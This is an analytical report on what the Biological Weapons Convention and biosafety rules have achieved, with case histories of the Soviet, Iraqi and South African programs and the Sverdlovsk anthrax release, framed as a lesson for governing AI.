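# What biosafety rules and bioweapons treaties have achieved, and what that implies for governing AI

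## Biological risk, the rules against it, and how to read a track record

Biological risk here means the chance that people, on purpose or by mistake, cause an outbreak of disease or a poisoning by a toxin from a living organism. It excludes natural epidemics, although vaccines and disease surveillance help against both kinds of outbreak. Since the early 1970s, governments and scientists have tried to reduce the risk with a treaty, export controls, laboratory rules, pauses in research and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. How well these measures worked matters for artificial intelligence as well as biology, because in both fields governments have to restrain a technology's harmful uses without giving up the useful ones.

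The rules address three risks. One is that a state builds biological weapons. States have money, trained staff and official secrecy, but they also sign agreements. The main tool against their weapons programs is therefore a treaty, backed by whatever means other governments have of checking on them.

Another risk is an attack by a group or an individual. Terrorists don't sign treaties, so governments rely on criminal law and on controlling access to what an attacker would need, such as pathogen stocks and specialised equipment.

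In a laboratory accident, a worker catches an infection, or a pathogen escapes in waste, in air or in a person who does not yet feel ill. The people who run laboratories mostly want to prevent this, so the rules consist more of guidance and training than of policing. Specialists use "biosafety" for protection against accidental infection or release, and "biosecurity" for protection against theft and deliberate misuse.

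The risks overlap in practice, since a secret weapons laboratory can accidentally release a pathogen and an employee of a legitimate laboratory can steal one. But a measure that works against one risk may do nothing about another. A locked freezer, for example, keeps out thieves but doesn't protect a technician whose glove tears.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the central treaty against state biological weapons programs. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of biological weapons, so governments could still build and keep them. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, counts 189 parties and describes the BWC as the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction.

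Six of the Biological Weapons Convention's fifteen articles matter most for judging its record. Under Article I, each party agrees never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. Whether an agent counts as a weapon depends on why someone holds it, not on a list of forbidden organisms, so a government may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The ban therefore covers agents that nobody has yet discovered, but a visitor who found the bacteria would still have to work out what they were for.

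Article III forbids a party to transfer biological weapons to anyone, or to help anyone make or acquire them. Article V commits the parties to consult one another when a problem arises. Article VI lets a party that suspects a breach ask the UN Security Council to investigate, and obliges the others to cooperate with any investigation. Since any of the Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions, Article VI offers little against them or their close allies. Article X, by contrast, commits the parties to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and gives each the right to take part.

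None of this binds private individuals directly, but Article IV requires each government to prohibit and prevent the same activities by anyone on its territory.

The BWC has no inspectorate, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, has an international organisation that carries out inspections. The BWC has a small Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, which the 2022 review conference decided to enlarge from three staff members to four (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2025). The Unit supports the treaty's meetings and handles the annual reports, called confidence-building measures, that parties undertake to send one another on their laboratories, disease outbreaks, vaccine plants and past weapons programs. As of September 2025, the record for reports submitted in a single year was 113 parties, or about three in five, and the treaty provides no inspectors to check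 the reports against the sites. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged use of biological weapons, but that power does not cover a hidden factory.

Since 2023 a working group of the parties has been negotiating ways to strengthen the treaty. Its agenda includes verification, meaning procedures that let others check whether a party is keeping its obligations. In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), the analyst Richard Guthrie reports that at the end of August 2026 delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of a draft report and had five working days left, in December, to settle the rest by consensus. The verification passages still under negotiation concerned what future discussions might cover, so inspections, if they ever come, are a long way off.

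### Biosafety levels

Laboratories sort their work with infectious agents into four biosafety levels (BSL), from least to most containment. According to *Laboratory Biosafety Level Criteria*, an older text from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), BSL-1 is for well-characterised agents not known to consistently cause disease in healthy adults. BSL-2 is for moderately hazardous agents, and BSL-3 is for those that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled. BSL-4 is for dangerous and exotic agents that pose a high risk of life-threatening disease, may spread through the air and have no available vaccine or therapy. Florida State University's *BSL-4* gives the Marburg virus as an example.

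In the United States, the levels come from a manual that the CDC and the National Institutes of Health have published since 1984. The foreword to CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* calls it advisory and "not intended to be a regulatory document", though some people use it as one. The manual's core principle is that a laboratory assesses the risk of each piece of work and chooses its precautions accordingly.

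The World Health Organization has moved further in that direction with the fourth edition of its laboratory manual, which no longer equates a pathogen's risk group with a biosafety level. When WHO (2021) announced the edition, it gave the example of COVID-19. People run rapid tests for the virus outside any laboratory, but growing it requires much heavier precautions. A biosafety level therefore describes the work being done more than the pathogen, and the number of high-level laboratories is only a rough guide to how much dangerous work they do.

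### Dual-use research

Knowledge, materials, equipment or software are dual-use if people can use them for both peaceful and harmful purposes. Most of microbiology is dual-use in a weak sense, because people who study how a disease spreads also learn something about how to spread it. Policy therefore concentrates on a smaller class, dual-use research of concern, where the possible misuse is direct and serious. Which research belongs in that class is a matter of judgement, and much of the disagreement in this field is about that.

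*Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the US research institute RAND, discusses a recent experiment in which scientists showed that AI models can design entirely new viruses. These viruses infect bacteria, not people, and similar ones may help doctors treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The worry is that other people could use a similar method to make something harmful.

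The BWC contains the same tension, between Article III's ban on assistance and Article X's promise of exchange, and states still disagree over it. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists transfer controls among the most contested subjects of the August 2026 talks. Some states wanted easier access to biological materials and technology, and others wanted to keep their sovereign authority to refuse. National oversight is also unsettled. In King's College London's *Boom in labs handling dangerous pathogens not matched by biosafety and biosecurity* (2023), Filippa Lentzos, who co-wrote the survey behind it, calls the management of dual-use research of concern the weakest part of the national systems surveyed.

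### Why the record is hard to read

The practical reason to study these measures is to estimate tractability, or how much of a problem more effort would remove. Past results are only indirect evidence of this. More effort may add little to a measure that has already achieved a lot, and a measure may have achieved little because it was underfunded. For example, a disappointing result from a support unit of four people is weak evidence about what a body with inspectors and a budget would achieve.

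A more basic obstacle is that measuring a rule's effect requires a comparison with what would have happened without it (the counterfactual), which nobody can observe. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Guthrie grants that people often call the BWC weak, but he points out that biological weapons did not become widespread in the way many commentators had feared, and he gives the treaty a major part in that success. We can at least try to observe whether the weapons spread, but not whether they would have spread without the treaty. Generals may have found the weapons unreliable, governments with nuclear weapons may have seen little use for them, or the work may have been harder than the commentators thought. Crediting the treaty would require evidence such as records of a government that considered a program and dropped it because of the ban. Guthrie may well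 be right, but the passage supplies no such evidence.

Violations also stay hidden. The BWC Implementation Support Unit describes biological weapons as "relatively easy to develop, transfer and conceal" compared with other weapons of mass destruction. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, ran an enormous secret program while it was a party. The number of known violations is therefore a minimum. It also rises when detection improves, so a treaty with good inspectors can appear less effective than a treaty with none.

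To judge from accident counts whether laboratories are getting safer, one needs to know how many laboratories there are and how much work they do. *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that no comprehensive list of BSL-3 laboratories exists. The figures for BSL-4 are better. King's College London found that the number in operation, under construction or planned had grown from 59 to 69 in two years. Its *Global BioLabs Report 2023* states that about three quarters of those in operation were in cities, which affects how far an escape might spread. If reported infections doubled over a decade, the count alone would not show whether practice had become worse, the amount of work had doubled, or staff had become more willing to report.

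The last difficulty is that catastrophes are rare, and here a short calculation helps. Take some kind of event that has not occurred since the BWC entered into force, for instance a biological attack that kills more than 100,000 people, and suppose that such events strike independently at a constant average rate of *r* a year. The chance of seeing none in *T* years is then e^(−*rT*). To find the highest rate that still fits reasonably well with a run of quiet years, set this chance at 5 percent and solve:

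e^(−*rT*) = 0.05, so *rT* = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*T*.

March 1975 to the autumn of 2026 is roughly 51 years, so the 95 percent upper bound is about 3/51, or just under 6 percent a year. At any higher rate, there would have been more than a 95 percent chance of at least one event by now.

That bound is very loose. A rate of 6 percent a year means an attack about every 17 years. If each attack killed a million people, the average toll would be close to 59,000 deaths a year, and 50 years without an attack would not rule out that rate at the usual statistical standard. Lowering the bound to 1 percent a year would take about 300 years without an attack.

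The 51 quiet years are also poor evidence that the treaty helped. Suppose the rate would have been 2 percent a year without the BWC, and that the treaty either halved it or made no difference. The chance of 51 quiet years is about 60 percent if the treaty halved the rate and 36 percent if it did nothing. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should end up only about 62 percent confident that the treaty worked.

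Even this is generous, because it assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful. Biology has changed so much since 1975 that the record of the 1980s may be a poor guide to the 2030s. The calculation also assumes that no such events have occurred. That seems safe for attacks that kill 100,000 people, but a small deliberate release could be mistaken for a natural outbreak. The calculation doesn't apply to laboratory escapes, because those have happened.

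### What to look for instead

Since the absence of catastrophe proves so little, the case for or against a measure has to rest on intermediate evidence, meaning events that are more common than catastrophes and lie somewhere on the path to them. Examples include a government ending a weapons program, someone detecting a violation, a state destroying its stocks, and a laboratory preventing infections that its older practices would have allowed.

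This evidence also needs careful interpretation. A program may end because the money ran out rather than because of a ban. A detected violation reflects well on whoever detected it, but it also suggests that the ban is a weak deterrent. Destroying a biological stockpile means less than destroying a chemical one, because living agents multiply and a government can replace what it destroyed from a small retained sample. Nobody can count averted infections directly, so researchers have to estimate them from the infection rate before a safety change or from the rate in laboratories that did not make the change.

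Four questions help to put such evidence in order for any single measure:

1. What did its makers mean it to stop?
2. What changed after they introduced it?
3. What would probably have happened without it?
4. What got past it?

It makes sense to begin with a treaty's aims, because a treaty between governments should not be blamed for a crime by one person with access to stored pathogens, unless its makers promised to prevent that too. Changes are the easiest part of a track record to document, but also the easiest to overrate. For example, 189 states have joined the BWC, which is a real change, but a state that never wanted biological weapons gives up nothing by joining.

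Estimating what would have happened without a rule or treaty will always involve some guesswork. Researchers can reduce it by comparing the same country before and after a rule, states inside a treaty with states outside it, or biological weapons with chemical weapons, whose treaty provides for inspectors. None of these comparisons fully isolates the effect of the rules. For example, states that stay out of a treaty tend to differ from members in other ways.

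A measure's failures often come to light only years later, through a defector, a court case or an opened archive. The list of recent failures is therefore probably too short, and a new measure will tend to look better than an old one just because it is newer.

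## The Soviet biological weapons program, 1972 to 1992

The Soviet Union signed the BWC in April 1972 and took on a special responsibility for it as one of the depositaries, which keep the treaty's official documents. At about the same time, its leaders decided to enlarge their biological weapons program. In *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists calls the resulting program "by far the largest and most sophisticated" ever undertaken.

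*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that all the official documents from the time remain secret, and that the officers who ran the program have spoken of it only to deny it. Outsiders have learned about it mainly from scientists in its civilian branch, who did not have the clearance to follow decisions at the top. Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg interviewed many of these scientists for a long history of the program that they published in 2012. *Book Review / The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Ludgate, 2012), a review of that history, repeats their warning that the existing picture was incomplete and came from a few, often flawed, primary sources.

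### A larger program behind a civilian front

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since about 1928, but by the late 1960s the work had stagnated. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the program, claimed that the military command considered ending it. Instead, the leadership decided to build a much bigger program around genetic engineering. Zilinskas's main estimate is that this happened between 1969 and 1971, but he also writes of a 1972 decision, and nobody outside Russia has seen the order. The program clearly violated the BWC once the treaty took effect in 1975.

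The Defence Ministry directed the work through the 15th Directorate of its General Staff and also ran its own closed institutes. Much of the research took place in organisations that looked civilian. The most important was Biopreparat, nominally a pharmaceutical enterprise. According to CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, Biopreparat's real job was to manage a secret project called Ferment, which used genetic engineering to develop new strains of pathogens. Ferment dealt with weapons against people, and a parallel project called Ekology with weapons against livestock and crops. The Ministry of Agriculture provided cover for some of the program's institutes.

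The program's civilian cover worked well because part of it was true. A top-secret order of 1971 gave priority to military biotechnology and called for the creation of Biopreparat, which began operating in 1973 or 1974, depending on the account. Another order, in 1974, set up a program to use the same science in medicine, farming and industry. If foreigners asked why the country was suddenly building so many microbiology institutes, officials could have truthfully cited this civilian work without mentioning the weapons.

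Estimates of the program's size vary with what people count. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* lists five Defence Ministry facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and production plants. A common estimate of Biopreparat's staff is 30,000 to 40,000. The highest figure, 65,000 people across the civilian and military branches, comes from a review quoted on the bookseller Abbey's page for the 2012 history *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. That figure covers 1928 to 1992, and it is unclear from the quotation whether that many people ever worked there at once. Production capacity is even harder to estimate. Biopreparat's factories were dual-use, so their wartime capacity is a poor guide to what they actually made.

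### Why Soviet leaders wanted it

One motive was a belief that the United States was cheating. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and over the next three years the US destroyed its stocks in front of reporters. In August 1972, a Soviet delegation under the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former US weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they all had to attend KGB briefings, where officers said the US program continued and the Soviet Union had to keep up.

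It is less clear whether the people in charge believed this. Zilinskas argues that senior intelligence officials had access to the raw reports and must have known that the US program had closed, but that military intelligence habitually exaggerated American capabilities to win money for weapons. US intelligence operatives may also have encouraged the mistake by spreading false stories about a secret American program after 1969, according to the history described in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). In at least one case, according to Leitenberg and Zilinskas, Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon because they believed that the US was doing the same.

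If Soviet leaders sincerely feared an American threat, a treaty with reliable inspections of American laboratories might have calmed them. Those inspections would have changed little if the threat was a pretext.

The case for a pretext rests on the motives of the two men whom Zilinskas considers most responsible. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo (the country's top decision-making body), wanted money to help Soviet biology catch up. It had fallen far behind because the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Stalin to suppress genetics. Ovchinnikov is said, perhaps wrongly, to have remarked that the party would not pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the military program since the 1950s, had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless.

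Genetic engineering gave both men an argument. The technique was so new that American scientists would soon pause some experiments over safety. Soviet planners were also used to copying whatever technology the US seemed to be pursuing. Vladimir Pasechnik, who later became the program's first defector, said that Ovchinnikov put the case to the party leadership in a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971, but Pasechnik knew its contents only from friends.

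The treaty may even have protected the program from criticism at home without making it less attractive to its sponsors. Zilinskas reports that the biological program had a higher classification than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal. Very few officers knew enough to object to it. This account is an inference about closed meetings.

### The Sverdlovsk anthrax release

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of 1.2 million east of Moscow. Anthrax mainly infects grazing animals, but people can catch it by handling an infected animal, eating its meat or, very rarely, breathing in the bacterium's spores. Soviet officials attributed the outbreak to contaminated meat, while US agencies blamed spores that had escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city.

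For more than a decade, nobody outside the Soviet Union could establish what had caused the outbreak. In 1988, two Soviet physicians who had dealt with it presented the official account in the US. They reported 96 cases and 64 deaths, and attributed every death to an intestinal infection. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and some of his colleagues found the account plausible but thought it needed more evidence. Western experts were divided, and the sceptics wanted evidence that only a visit could provide.

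Meselson had been requesting an on-site investigation for years, and his team worked in the city in June 1992 and August 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how the team reconstructed the outbreak although the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. They started from a list of 68 dead, which the Russian government used to compensate families. They checked it against gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and asked relatives and survivors where each patient had been. From this they compiled a table of 77 patients, of whom 66 had died and 11 had survived.

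The autopsies already contradicted the official story, because they indicated that the victims had inhaled the spores (Meselson, 1993, *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*).

The team then mapped where 66 of the patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April. Fifty-seven of these places were in a narrow strip about 4 km long, which ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more patients lived in the strip but worked elsewhere. Livestock had also died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 km away.

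The team dated the release using five victims who lived and worked outside the strip but had attended army reserve classes inside it, beginning on Monday, 2 April. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. Weather records from the city's airport showed that between those dates the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, and it seldom did so for the rest of the month. Meselson and colleagues concluded that the spores had escaped from the military facility that day. Bad meat, the official explanation, would not have caused illness in a straight line downwind of the facility. In The Moscow Times' *Anthrax probe points to military lab*, Meselson, who had once found the official account plausible, calls the result "definitive proof".

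The number of deaths is less certain than the cause. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* mentions witnesses who spoke of about 105 deaths and an article that claimed as many as a thousand. It gives the official Soviet toll as 66, but Meselson and colleagues give it as 64. The field study counted 66 deaths, which is a firm minimum because almost all the victims are named. The team thought that the government's list might include everyone who died. If so, the official toll was close to correct, although Soviet officials lied about the cause.

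The study did not establish what the staff of Compound 19 had been doing or why the spores escaped. According to one later account, repeated in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, workers removed a clogged exhaust filter and failed to replace it. In *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016) analysed bacterial DNA from two of the victims and found an apparently natural strain with no sign of genetic engineering. The accident therefore revealed something of the program's older work but gave no evidence of the newer genetic work.

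Even a perfect map of the victims could not have proved a breach of the BWC, because officials at the facility said they had been developing a vaccine, which the treaty allows. The Soviet Union could have vetoed any Security Council investigation, and there was no concerted international response. Zilinskas reports that the authorities shut the production plant soon after the accident and moved its work to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, so the program continued.

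### The defectors and the visits of 1991

By the mid-1980s, British and American intelligence agencies had plenty of evidence that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty, but the issue only got the attention of heads of government after Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989. Zilinskas dates the defection to March, but a British participant in the later inspections put it late in the year. Pasechnik, a senior director in Biopreparat at the Institute of Ultrapure Preparations in Leningrad, described a program about ten times as large as Western officials had suspected. President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who agreed to let a joint team visit sites connected with Biopreparat.

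The two sides spent months negotiating the length of the visits, the conditions of access and the boundaries of each site. Soviet officials used the time to clean up the institutes and prepare cover stories. In January 1991, the team visited four institutes that British and American officials had chosen because Pasechnik knew them well.

At Obolensk, near Moscow, the hosts kept the visitors out of important laboratories, using quarantine as an excuse. At Koltsovo in Siberia, technical staff admitted to researching smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts passed off test chambers as equipment for agricultural projects. The visitors found no single conclusive piece of evidence, but they left more convinced than before that the program was offensive.

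Soviet officials insisted on a return visit and toured four US sites in December 1991. They saw derelict production equipment and bunkers from before 1969 and claimed that the US had kept a mothballed capability.

Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat, was on the Soviet side of both sets of visits. He defected to the US in 1992 and took the name Ken Alibek. He had a better overview of Biopreparat than Pasechnik and could confirm that his colleagues had deceived the inspectors before and during the visits. His testimony is also limited, because Biopreparat's managers did not take part in the highest decisions. The British and American inspectors came to see Biopreparat as the edge of a program whose centre was military, so most of what outsiders know concerns the part they consider less central.

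President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992 that the Soviet program had violated the BWC, and ordered it to stop. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region at the time of the anthrax release. In May 1992, a newspaper quoted him as saying of the release, "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause." The head of his own disarmament committee then cast doubt on that explanation. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have gone back to saying that the Soviet program was purely defensive, while the US still accuses Russia of breaking the treaty.

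### Why the trilateral process stalled

In September 1992, Britain, the US and Russia issued a joint statement known as the Trilateral Agreement. Russia declared that it had ended its offensive research and dismantled its production lines. It agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, provided that commercial secrets were protected. The three governments also planned working groups on topics including biological defence and the conversion of weapons plants, but little came of these apart from the visits.

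The visits were supposed to take place at 24 hours' notice, but sometimes the notice was a whole weekend. In October 1993 and January 1994, British and American teams went to plants at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, and returned to Obolensk. At the first three they found signs of weapons work since 1975, including large, hardened production buildings and space for weapons-filling lines. But the agreed round covered only four sites, and Russian officials defined a "site" by legal ownership instead of by the fence around it. To enter a neighbouring building owned by another organisation, the visitors had to give up a visit somewhere else.

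Russia also used its right to visit American sites, and two of the three it chose in February 1994 belonged to the drug company Pfizer. The company was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let the Russians in. The episode caused lasting resentment in the American drug industry, whose hostility later helped turn the US government against an inspection protocol for the BWC.

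The main obstacle was the Defence Ministry, whose biological institutes Britain and the US wanted to visit. Russia refused. It also failed to give a full account of the old Soviet program, although the other two governments had presented confidential accounts of theirs. Western leaders could have pressed harder, but they wanted Russia's cooperation on other problems that looked easier to solve. Talks petered out after 1995. In April 1996, the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the US secretary of state about the process and received no reply.

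The visits confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said and encouraged Yeltsin's admission. Russia dismantled some equipment at Obolensk, and several plants changed to civilian work. It is uncertain how much of this was due to the inspectors, because the Russian economy was collapsing and some institutes had to find paying customers anyway. The Federation of American Scientists says that the program continued at least into the 1990s. The 2012 history concludes that the Russian Defence Ministry keeps a "residual ability" to maintain an offensive program, according to Theriot's review in the US Air Force's *Strategic Studies Quarterly*.

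### Would inspectors have caught it?

Many people conclude that the BWC failed because it had no inspectors, and the Sverdlovsk case supports them. In two visits, a small team of academics used gravestones, interviews and airport weather records to answer a question that governments had argued about for over a decade. If the treaty had given outsiders a right to investigate suspicious outbreaks, they might have reached the same answer in 1979, when the hospital records still existed. The visits of the 1990s also found physical evidence of weapons work despite obstruction. A government that expects no inspectors can also build on a huge scale without spending much on concealment.

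The opposing view is that under any inspection terms a government could have obtained in the 1970s, inspectors would have missed the program or believed its cover stories. The 1991 visits strongly support this view. The inspectors knew which institutes to choose and what to look for because Pasechnik, a defector, had told them. Without a defector, a team at Biopreparat would have seen drug and vaccine research in buildings with unusually strict containment, and would have had no independent way to check its hosts' claims. The Soviet state owned every site and could prepare for a visit even at short notice. Foreign inspectors never entered the Defence Ministry's institutes, even when the government was at its weakest and most open.

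The finds of the 1990s are also an imperfect guide to what treaty inspections would have uncovered, because Soviet planners designed those plants when no treaty allowed foreigners to inspect them. If the BWC had provided for inspections from the start, the planners would presumably have hidden the work better or moved more of it to military bases. The Soviet Union may well have refused to sign such a treaty in 1972, since visits like those of 1991 were hardly conceivable before Gorbachev.

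The inspection teams of the 1990s were lied to constantly and mostly knew it, so the claim that inspectors would have been fooled goes too far. But they lacked proof that would convince someone who did not want to believe them, because nearly everything they saw had some possible civilian use. This also made it hard for innocent hosts to clear themselves. Petrovsky's tour of American laboratories in 1972 did not reassure Moscow, and neither did the visits of December 1991. A cooperative host could do better. When Russian inspectors came to Evans Medical, a vaccine company in Liverpool, in March 1994, the company gave them wide access and, in the British view, showed that it had done nothing wrong.

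Routine inspections alone would probably not have exposed the Soviet program in the 1970s. They could have made it more expensive and perhaps smaller, since a program with tens of thousands of staff is harder to disguise when foreigners have a right to visit. Combining inspections with intelligence offered the best chance of catching it. Inspectors used Pasechnik's information to decide where to go, and what they saw gave governments reason to trust the rest of his account. This combination might have worked several years earlier if a right to inspect had existed when intelligence agencies first became suspicious. Other governments would still have had to decide what to do if the Soviet Union, a nuclear power, refused to open its military sites.

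## Other states under the Biological Weapons Convention, and the failed attempt to add inspections

The Soviet Union was an unusual member of the BWC, so to judge what the treaty achieved we also need to look at what other governments did, starting with one that gave up its biological weapons before the treaty existed.

### The American decision of 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the US offensive biological weapons program, which dated from the Second World War. He extended the decision to toxins a few months later. He ended the program more than two years before the BWC and asked for nothing in return.

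Nixon said publicly that the effects of biological weapons were unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable. In private, according to his speechwriter William Safire, he said the US would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Officials also worried about proliferation. Biological weapons are cheap compared with nuclear ones, so a nuclear power has little to gain from showing other countries that they are worth having. Nixon presented the decision as an example to others, in a sentence quoted in *A very thin gruel, indeed*, The Trench's commentary on recent American policy.

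American field trials in the 1960s had suggested that biological weapons could affect very large areas, so this decision is weaker evidence that they don't work than people sometimes claim. The doubts behind it were about whether the US had any use for a weapon that acts slowly, depends on the weather and adds little to a nuclear arsenal. A government without nuclear weapons, or with a different kind of target, might decide otherwise.

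### Iraq

Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but ratified it only in June 1991, when the Gulf War ceasefire required it to. It was therefore not a full party while it built its biological weapons. A state that has signed but not ratified a treaty is supposed to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, but this duty is much vaguer than the ban itself.

Iraq's program began in the 1970s, lapsed, and resumed in the mid-1980s during the war with Iran. Iraq later said that by January 1991 it had filled more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads with anthrax bacteria or toxins. It never used any of these weapons.

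After the war, the UN Security Council sent inspectors from a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). They could go anywhere in Iraq without notice, and economic sanctions were to stay in place until they were satisfied. Even so, it took them four years to establish what Iraq had done. Iraqi officials at first admitted only to some research. When inspectors visited the main production plant, Al Hakam, in 1991, the Iraqis told them it was for animal feed.

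The inspectors made their breakthrough with trade records. By early 1995, they had learned from foreign suppliers that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of material for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used. On 1 July, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents but denied putting them in weapons. In August, Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programs and was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and warheads with the agents, and handed over many documents. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

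The inspectors had obtained the admission of production before Kamel defected, though accounts often credit his defection. In that respect, Iraq is stronger evidence for the value of inspection than the Soviet visits of 1991, in which the inspectors relied on the defector Pasechnik from the start. However, UNSCOM's powers came from Iraq's military defeat, and no government would grant them in an ordinary treaty.

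In 2002, US intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake about Iraq, judging that it again had an active biological weapons program. After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for the program and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stocks in 1991. It found no direct evidence of plans for a new program after 1996.

### South Africa

South Africa ratified the BWC in 1975, so its secret program, Project Coast, violated the treaty. Coast began in 1981 under an army doctor, Wouter Basson, and combined chemical and biological work. Much of the work took place in front companies that looked like ordinary private laboratories. Coast was tiny compared with the Soviet program, and its best-documented biological work was on poisons and pathogens for killing individual opponents of apartheid.

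No BWC procedure exposed Coast. The government wound it down in the early 1990s as apartheid ended, and American and British diplomats privately pressed for a full account. Most of what the public knows emerged after police arrested Basson on drug charges in 1997 and during hearings of South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission in 1998. A court acquitted Basson of all charges in 2002.

Routine inspections probably would not have caught Coast. A team looking for large fermentation plants could have overlooked a small company that appeared to do veterinary research. Nor should a program like this be judged by its military usefulness, because a weapon can be useful for assassination even if it would not work on a battlefield.

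### Current accusations

The US State Department publishes a yearly assessment of whether other countries are keeping their arms control agreements. Its *2025 Arms Control Treaty Compliance Report* (2025) has a chapter on the BWC, with separate entries for countries of concern, including China and North Korea. In recent reports, the department has stated that Russia and North Korea have offensive programs and are violating the treaty. It makes weaker claims about China and Iran. It has described Chinese research with possible weapons uses and said it cannot tell whether China eliminated an older program, and it has raised concerns about Iran's intentions and dual-use research. All four governments deny breaking the treaty.

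Outsiders can do little to check these judgements, because the published versions contain few details and the intelligence behind them is secret. Western intelligence has also erred in both directions. Before Pasechnik defected, officials thought the Soviet program was about a tenth of the size he described, and in 2002 they described an Iraqi program that no longer existed. A US accusation is therefore a good reason to look more closely at a country, but it is far from proof.

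Russia has made accusations too. *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*, a commentary from the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, reports that Russia's ambassador in Geneva accused Germany in May 2026 of running a military biological program in Ukraine. The commentary also says that Germany failed to submit its annual confidence-building report in 2026, for the first time in 40 years, and treats this as a ground for suspicion. Even if Germany did miss the report, that is poor evidence of a weapons program, since dozens of countries fail to report every year.

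### How many programs before and after?

Any comparison of the number of programs before and after 1975 depends heavily on the standard of proof. At least five governments worked on offensive biological weapons at some point between 1945 and 1972: the US, the Soviet Union, Britain, Canada and France. There is strong public evidence that three governments did so after the treaty took effect: the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa. The table gives the best-documented cases from both periods.

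| State | Main years of the program | Position under the BWC | What mainly ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1940 to the late 1950s | No treaty yet | Cost and a growing reliance on nuclear weapons |
| United States | 1943 to 1969 | No treaty yet | Doubts about military value; nuclear weapons |
| Soviet Union | 1928 to at least 1992 | Party from 1975 | Defectors, foreign pressure and the Soviet collapse, though how completely it ended is disputed |
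| Iraq | Mid-1980s to 1991 | Signatory only | Defeat in war and UN inspection |
| South Africa | 1981 to about 1993 | Party from 1975 | The end of apartheid |

The number of suspected programs is higher and has changed differently over time. In 1993, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment listed eight states that were generally reported to have undeclared offensive programs, among them Iran, Iraq, Libya, Syria, China and North Korea. In recent years, Washington has flatly accused only Russia and North Korea of having one. If all these lists are right, the number of programs rose for nearly 20 years after the treaty and then fell. But some of the countries on the 1993 list may never have had a serious program, and the counts would miss any program that nobody suspected.

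We can say with more confidence that biological weapons remained rare. Only a handful of the convention's roughly 190 members have ever faced a credible accusation, although many more have the trained biologists and industry that a program would need.

### Three explanations

One explanation for this rarity is the treaty and the norm behind it. The norm is clearly real in one sense, since no government says that it has biological weapons or wants them. Openly declaring such a program has become politically impossible, according to the Russian International Affairs Council's commentary. Secrecy makes these weapons less useful, because an army can hardly train its troops to use a weapon, or a government threaten an enemy with it, if nobody is supposed to know that it exists.

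But the norm better explains why programs are secret than why there are few of them. None of the programs in the table ended mainly because a government decided to obey the BWC, and membership did not stop the Soviet Union or South Africa from running programs. If the treaty prevented programs, it did so in countries that never started one, and a decision not to start leaves little evidence.

The low military usefulness of biological weapons explains the American case well, and it would also explain why so many governments joined the treaty without much argument. It explains the Soviet program less well, because Soviet leaders were willing to spend heavily on the weapons, though a few ambitious sponsors may have mattered more there than any demand from the army.

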